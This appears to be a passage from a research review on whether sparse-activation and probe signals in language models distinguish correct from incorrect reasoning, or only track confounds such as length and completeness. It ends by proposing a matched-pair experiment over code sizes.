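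In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to one grade-school problem and recorded activations only at the last token. On average, the 913 solutions that GPT-4o judged correct lay 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 it judged incorrect lay 1.029 away. Plots for other benchmarks, each based on a single problem, showed the same pattern.

This result resembles agreement between neuron sets, but it is less impressive because of the choice of problem. When more than 90% of solutions are correct, the correct ones determine where the centre is, so they will be close to it on average if they resemble one another at all. They also end with the same answer, which probably makes their last activations similar. The distance measures consensus, as a majority vote does, so if most of the solutions shared a wrong answer, the centre would probably lie among those instead.

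Zhang and colleagues used this distance as a training reward and compared several ways of aggregating over tokens. On GSM8K, the smallest model reached 61.3% accuracy with rewards from the last token and 58.7% with rewards averaged over all tokens. Two larger models showed similar differences. The last token seems to carry a cleaner signal here, which fits the idea that averaging can dilute it, but trained accuracy measures separability only indirectly.

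### Neurons that differ in either direction

All the scores so far reduce a solution's activity to a single number. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared individual neurons in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. Some were more active in correct solutions, such as neuron 3028 in layer 27, and others were more active in incorrect ones, such as neurons 246 and 1908 in layer 26. Summing these neurons' activity would lose much of the signal. Probes on the activations at the last token had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.76.

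Dong and colleagues also changed the activations of neurons whose average activation was positive in one group and negative in the other, pushing them towards their values in correct solutions. They did this only when a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. With Qwen3-1.7B, the number of solved problems rose from 11 to 14 of 23 on AIME 2024 and from 9 to 12 of 22 on AIME 2025. Pushing random neurons lowered both numbers by three.

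The intervention worked best when it changed about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the total. With 2,000, accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 6 points lower, a difference of one or two problems. This resembles a peak at an intermediate number of changed neurons. Because a neuron can be useful for detecting an error and harmful to alter, the result is only weak evidence about how many neurons a score should use.

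Steering improved accuracy but also made the model's state move less from layer to layer. By contrast, in the Qwen3 models that Furuya and Tanimura tested on GSM8K, movement between layers was somewhat larger in correct solutions, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68. The amount of movement is therefore a doubtful sign of good reasoning.

### Low dimension and concentrated activity

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of a model's path through activation space, meaning the number of independent directions in which the path varies locally. This dimension was below ten in many models, even though each token has thousands of activations. They also computed an "information volume", which grows as the path spreads out along its directions. The best models combined a low dimension with a high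 volume.

That sounds like a middle regime between too few dimensions and too many, and they describe it in similar terms. Their score for a model, though, is

log(D) × V / exp(0.1 × D′)

where D is the dimension of the model's vocabulary vectors, V is the information volume and D′ is the dimension of the path. With the other two quantities fixed, the score always rises as D′ falls. A dimension can be too low only if V falls with it.

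The score ranked models in nearly the same order as their benchmark results, with rank correlations above 0.9. But model size could explain part of the correlation, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and the formula for V includes the width of the activation vector, which is generally larger in bigger models. Ma, Luo and colleagues call their score descriptive and correlational, and they did not compare correct with incorrect solutions. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a small K. For example, a path around a circle has one dimension, but the circle can be tilted so that moving along it changes every activation.

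Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured sparsity more directly, as the share of the sum of squared activations that comes from the largest 10% of activations. They measured it in the last layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. Activations were more concentrated on harder problems. The correlation between concentration and the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 was above 0.89, apparently using averages for each level. For 10,000 individual problems from another set, they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but with that many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 is enough to reach that value. They acknowledge that the pattern may not be obvious in single examples.

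Since models fail more often on hard problems, errors should then tend to follow sparser states, but in neuron-agreement decoding, incorrect solutions used more neurons. Both findings can be true because sparsity here describes how concentrated the activations are at a single token, while neuron-agreement decoding measures how many different neurons are active over thousands of tokens. Neuron-agreement decoding uses 500 neurons per token in every case, so it would not detect a change in concentration.

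For the same reason, it doesn't replicate UniCog's finding that activation is stronger in wrong solutions. UniCog measures the strength of a fixed number of entries, while neuron-agreement decoding measures the variety of a fixed number of neurons. Both link errors to more activity, broadly defined, but either finding could be true without the other.

### Why a measured count says little about K

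These observations don't show how separability would change with K, because changing K would change the counts in both groups. If, at a threshold of 500 neurons per token, correct solutions used 20,000 different neurons on average and incorrect ones 25,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000, d-prime would be 1. At 250 per token, both averages and the standard deviation would probably fall, and d-prime could rise or fall.

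The higher count and the errors could also share a common cause. A model that is uncertain how to solve a problem may try several approaches, which activates more neurons, and may also be more likely to fail. Forcing it to use fewer neurons would not reduce that uncertainty. The steering experiment avoids this problem by changing activity directly, but it changes particular neurons, so it doesn't show whether the number of active neurons matters.

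Neuron-agreement decoding would nevertheless allow an unusually clean test of K, because the model and solutions would stay the same and no encoder would need retraining. Researchers could take the 64 solutions per problem, count neurons at thresholds of 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 per token, and compute the AUC at each one. The published experiments use only 500.

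## Tests of whether the signal is correctness

Incorrect solutions may be longer, come from harder problems, or stop before reaching an answer. A score that depends on any of these properties can have a high AUC, and a clear best K and d, without measuring correctness.

### Complete answers and good reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 2,000 solutions, to find features of good reasoning. Each solution already had a reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to mark good attempts. They labelled the 1,000 high-reward solutions as good reasoning and the 1,000 low-reward ones as bad.

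Nagilla and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each solution's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups form distinct clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The full code scored 0.005. When they kept only the entries that individually separated the groups and projected them onto a low-dimensional map, the score rose to 0.79. As they acknowledge, the selection step produces this rise, because they measured separation on the same entries they had chosen for separating the groups.

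A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Three structural cues (length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer) gave 0.70, and length alone gave 0.60. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones, so this cue alone gives an AUC of 0.65.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is largely between complete and incomplete solutions. Completeness clearly matters, but these results don't establish that it explains most of the separation. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20. The text classifier also still scored 0.83 without digits and answer-formatting words, so other differences in wording must account for much of its success.

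They repeated the procedure with an SAE trained on ordinary text, without any reward. This SAE did not separate the groups. The silhouette score was 0.012, and no entry passed their selection threshold. But a silhouette score can be near zero even when the code contains a clear signal. If two groups lie three standard deviations apart along one of 1,000 equally noisy dimensions, the score is about 0.002, although that dimension has an AUC of 0.98.

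The total activation of this SAE, the closest equivalent here to UniCog's score, had an AUC of 0.61. Length had almost the same AUC, so total activation may reflect little besides length. All these results come from single training runs.

### Length and difficulty

Length can be a much stronger cue than it was there. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 in eight models. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.47 after the researchers subtracted the part of the count that length predicts.

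Subtraction of this kind usually assumes a linear relationship. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), on questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy was highest for solutions at or slightly below the average length of correct ones, and lower for shorter or longer solutions. A linear correction would leave much of that pattern in place. Comparing solutions of similar length, as UniCog does with length bands, avoids this problem but leaves much less data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), pairing reasoning prompts with factual questions of nearly identical length left only 20 usable examples.

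Neither approach works when the confound and the label coincide. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and they concluded that the probes detected format. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the effect of the source also removed any average difference between the types of reasoning. A study of correctness would have the same problem if all its incorrect solutions were incomplete.

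Differences in problem difficulty can also inflate an AUC. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) predicted whether programs written by two language models would pass their tests. They trained each predictor on one programming language and tested it on another. The AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Much of the apparent success came from recognising problems that the model often fails, which doesn't help a vote like UniCog's, because it ranks solutions to one problem.

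### What the wording already gives away

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes that a probe on hidden states is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier on simple features of the prompt, such as its subject and length. The same standard can apply to the text of a solution.

Results on that comparison are mixed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of an answer picked the correct one of two answers to the same question in 71% of 237 pairs. A classifier on the words in those tokens picked the correct one in 76%.

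Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the opposite for Qwen2.5-3B. After the first reasoning step, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. Correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly in length. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that probes beat text classifiers in three models, but they were recognising reasoning operations such as decomposition, not errors.

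Yuan and colleagues' result is good evidence that hidden states can contain information that the wording doesn't, but their probe was less useful for ranking solutions to the same problem. On full solutions, it had an AUC of 0.95 across problems. When they compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, d-prime was 0.55, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.65. In three other models, d-prime ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. When they used the probe to choose one of 12 solutions, it chose a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

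UniCog computes its code from the text alone, so comparing it with a classifier on word frequencies would show whether the code adds anything to simple cues in the wording. Liu and colleagues did not include such a classifier among their baselines.

### Inserting cue words into other text

Many studies look for reasoning features by comparing reasoning text with other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether the SAE entries found this way respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 entries that best distinguished the two kinds of text. They found the words that activated each entry most strongly, inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, and measured the entry's response.

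Between 45% and 90% of the entries responded, meaning they showed a significant effect with a d-prime of at least 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, the share was 23% to 66% in the 14 main combinations. The researchers tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest response, which raises all these figures somewhat.

They then examined 248 entries that had not responded. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to write text that activated each entry but contained no reasoning, and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it no longer activated the entry. No entry met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

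That definition is strict, since a single entry has to activate for reasoning in any wording and for nothing else. The test would be more convincing if a feature known to be genuine had passed it. The researchers also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many entries, none of which would pass alone.

These failure rates don't apply directly to signals of correctness, because correct and incorrect solutions both contain reasoning. But they are a reason to run the same test on entries such as 3576, 11211 and 12000 in UniCog. Taking the words that most activate these entries and inserting them into correct solutions would show whether the entries respond to errors or to particular words.

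### Different ways to fail

Incorrect solutions also fail in different ways. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took incorrect solutions by two Qwen3 models, restarted them from many intermediate steps, usually eight times per step, and recorded how often the model still reached the correct answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. Other solutions were recoverable until one step ruined them, and others remained recoverable throughout, so another attempt could have succeeded.

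A probe trained to predict final correctness had an AUC of 0.81 for both the 4B and the 8B model, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven properties of the text. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of five variables, including length and difficulty, the probe's AUC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. The probe therefore uses some information beyond those five variables, but it performs only slightly better than the text classifier.

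For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of the failures in which one step ruined the solution and 47% of those that another attempt could have fixed. A miss means the probe gave an incorrect solution at least a 50% chance of being correct. Most solutions were correct, so even a well-calibrated probe would miss many errors at that cutoff. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either rate, but a probe with a different training design ranked the groups in the opposite order using the same hidden states. A score's AUC can therefore depend on the mix of failures in the data, and the best K might too.

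No single probe found the ruinous step better than a rule that always points to the same fraction of the solution's length. For the 4B model, a probe trained for this task came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, and the rule did in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step. Two sets of restarts disagreed about the type of failure for 84 of 815 solutions, and this label noise may hide more of that information.

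Subhnil and colleagues report one result that favours large sparse codes. They used a classifier to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from problems where one step ruined the solution. It did better with sparse activations than with the hidden states, which were 40 to 64 times narrower. The researchers suspect that the sparse code's width explains part of this advantage, but they did not compare the code with a random one of the same width.

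### Changing the entries

A signal can also track correctness without helping to cause the error. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which two coordinates of a model's activations always have the same value, but the model uses only the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, although changing the first has no effect. The paper also proves that natural texts generally cannot reveal the effect of moving activations in a direction in which they never vary across those texts.

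Guo and colleagues tested four models on tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. Nudging an entry typically had only 3% to 5% of the effect that a probe on that entry implied. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change, were much more accurate. When they switched off single entries, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probes read only the last token.

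These results don't count against using activation to rank solutions in a vote, which requires only that activation correlate with correctness. They do matter for the explanation that errors bring redundant signals into the reasoning, because that explanation is about what happens inside the model.

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe's error signal to improve reasoning. Subtracting the direction the probe had learned changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Mixing in hidden states from correct solutions in equal parts lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but does not cause them. The evidence that it does not cause them is weak, because a crude intervention can fail for other reasons. In Bal's toy model, for example, steering an entry in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because a ReLU cut off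 the change.

There is also evidence that some error signals are causal. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, replaced the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B with sparse transcoders that use a Top-K rule. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of how the active entries influenced one another and the output. A classifier then predicted errors from properties of the graph, such as the number and strength of the active entries:

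| Task | Graph classifier, AUC | Best baseline, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The baselines used output probabilities or hidden states, and none was a classifier trained on the text, so surface cues could explain some of the advantage. The signal also transferred poorly. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.57, and one trained on Boolean logic had an AUC of 0.44. A general signature of errors, such as broader activity, should have transferred better.

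Zhao and colleagues then corrected individual errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. An entry associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. When the researchers set that entry to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening an entry that was not active enough. Two cases can't show how common such causes are, but one error came with too much activity and the other with too little. In a plain sum of activity, the low activity in the second case would count as a sign of correctness.

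### The best K for a cue and for an error

In the simplified model with a stable cue and a thinly spread signal, a small K keeps the cue and discards most of the signal. If completeness is the cue and correctness is the spread-out signal, the best K depends on which of the two separates the groups.

Suppose 16 active entries respond to incompleteness, each with a value that is higher by 1 in incorrect solutions because more of those are unfinished. The error itself raises every active entry by 0.01. All entries have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers match the solutions for completeness, only the small shift remains:

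| K | AUC of the sum, unmatched | AUC of the sum, matched |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The smallest code separates correct from incorrect solutions best when the solutions are unmatched and worst when they are matched. The signal of correctness is in fact easiest to read from large codes, but someone who ran only the unmatched sweep would conclude that large codes scatter it.

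Nobody knows whether real signals of correctness are spread this thinly. Work by Campos and colleagues suggests that some related signals are compact. They found a six-dimensional part of Qwen3-Coder's activations that predicted when the model's own judgment of a program was right, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 on new programming languages. Random parts of the same size reached 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of dimensions mattered more than their number. The result did not hold consistently for a second model. A compact signal, like a low intrinsic dimension, does not imply that a small K is enough.

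### A sweep that would tell them apart

A better sweep would start with many solutions to problems that a model solves only some of the time. Researchers would discard unfinished solutions, then pair correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem that have nearly the same number of tokens and sentences. This holds difficulty, completeness and length roughly constant. Matching discards most of the data, so the pool has to be large, perhaps 64 solutions for each of several thousand problems.

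Two artificial sets of pairs would show what the code responds to:

- Correct solutions with and without their final answer differ in completeness but contain no errors.
- Correct solutions before and after someone changes one number in one step differ in correctness but hardly at all in form.

UniCog's encoder can process edited text like any other, so neither set requires new solutions from the original model.

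The sweep should cover every combination of several values of K and d. Each combination needs at least five training runs from different random starts, each long enough for the reconstruction error to level off. The decoder should receive the same number of prefix vectors at every d. Reporting reconstruction error and dead entries for each run would reveal codes that had trained badly.

For each code, researchers would report the AUC of the sum, the maximum and a trained probe, along with the gap and standard deviation of the scores. In matched pairs, AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. With 5,000 pairs from different problems, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of 0.007, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 would be detectable if training runs varied little. The baseline would be a classifier on word frequencies, and length alone should give an AUC close to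 0.5 if the matching has worked. Researchers would choose the best K and d on half the problems and report results on the other half, to avoid favouring settings that scored well by chance.

The possible results have different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The sum peaks at intermediate K and d on matched pairs, in most training runs | Intermediate codes do separate correctness best |
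| The sum peaks on unmatched solutions but not on matched pairs | The peak came from length, completeness or difficulty |
| The sum gets worse at large K on matched pairs, but the probe does not | The signal is still in the code, and the extra entries add noise to the sum |
| The sum and the probe both get worse at small K on matched pairs | The small code has lost the signal |
| The best K is smaller for missing answers than for changed numbers | A surface cue survives a small K better than a signal of error |
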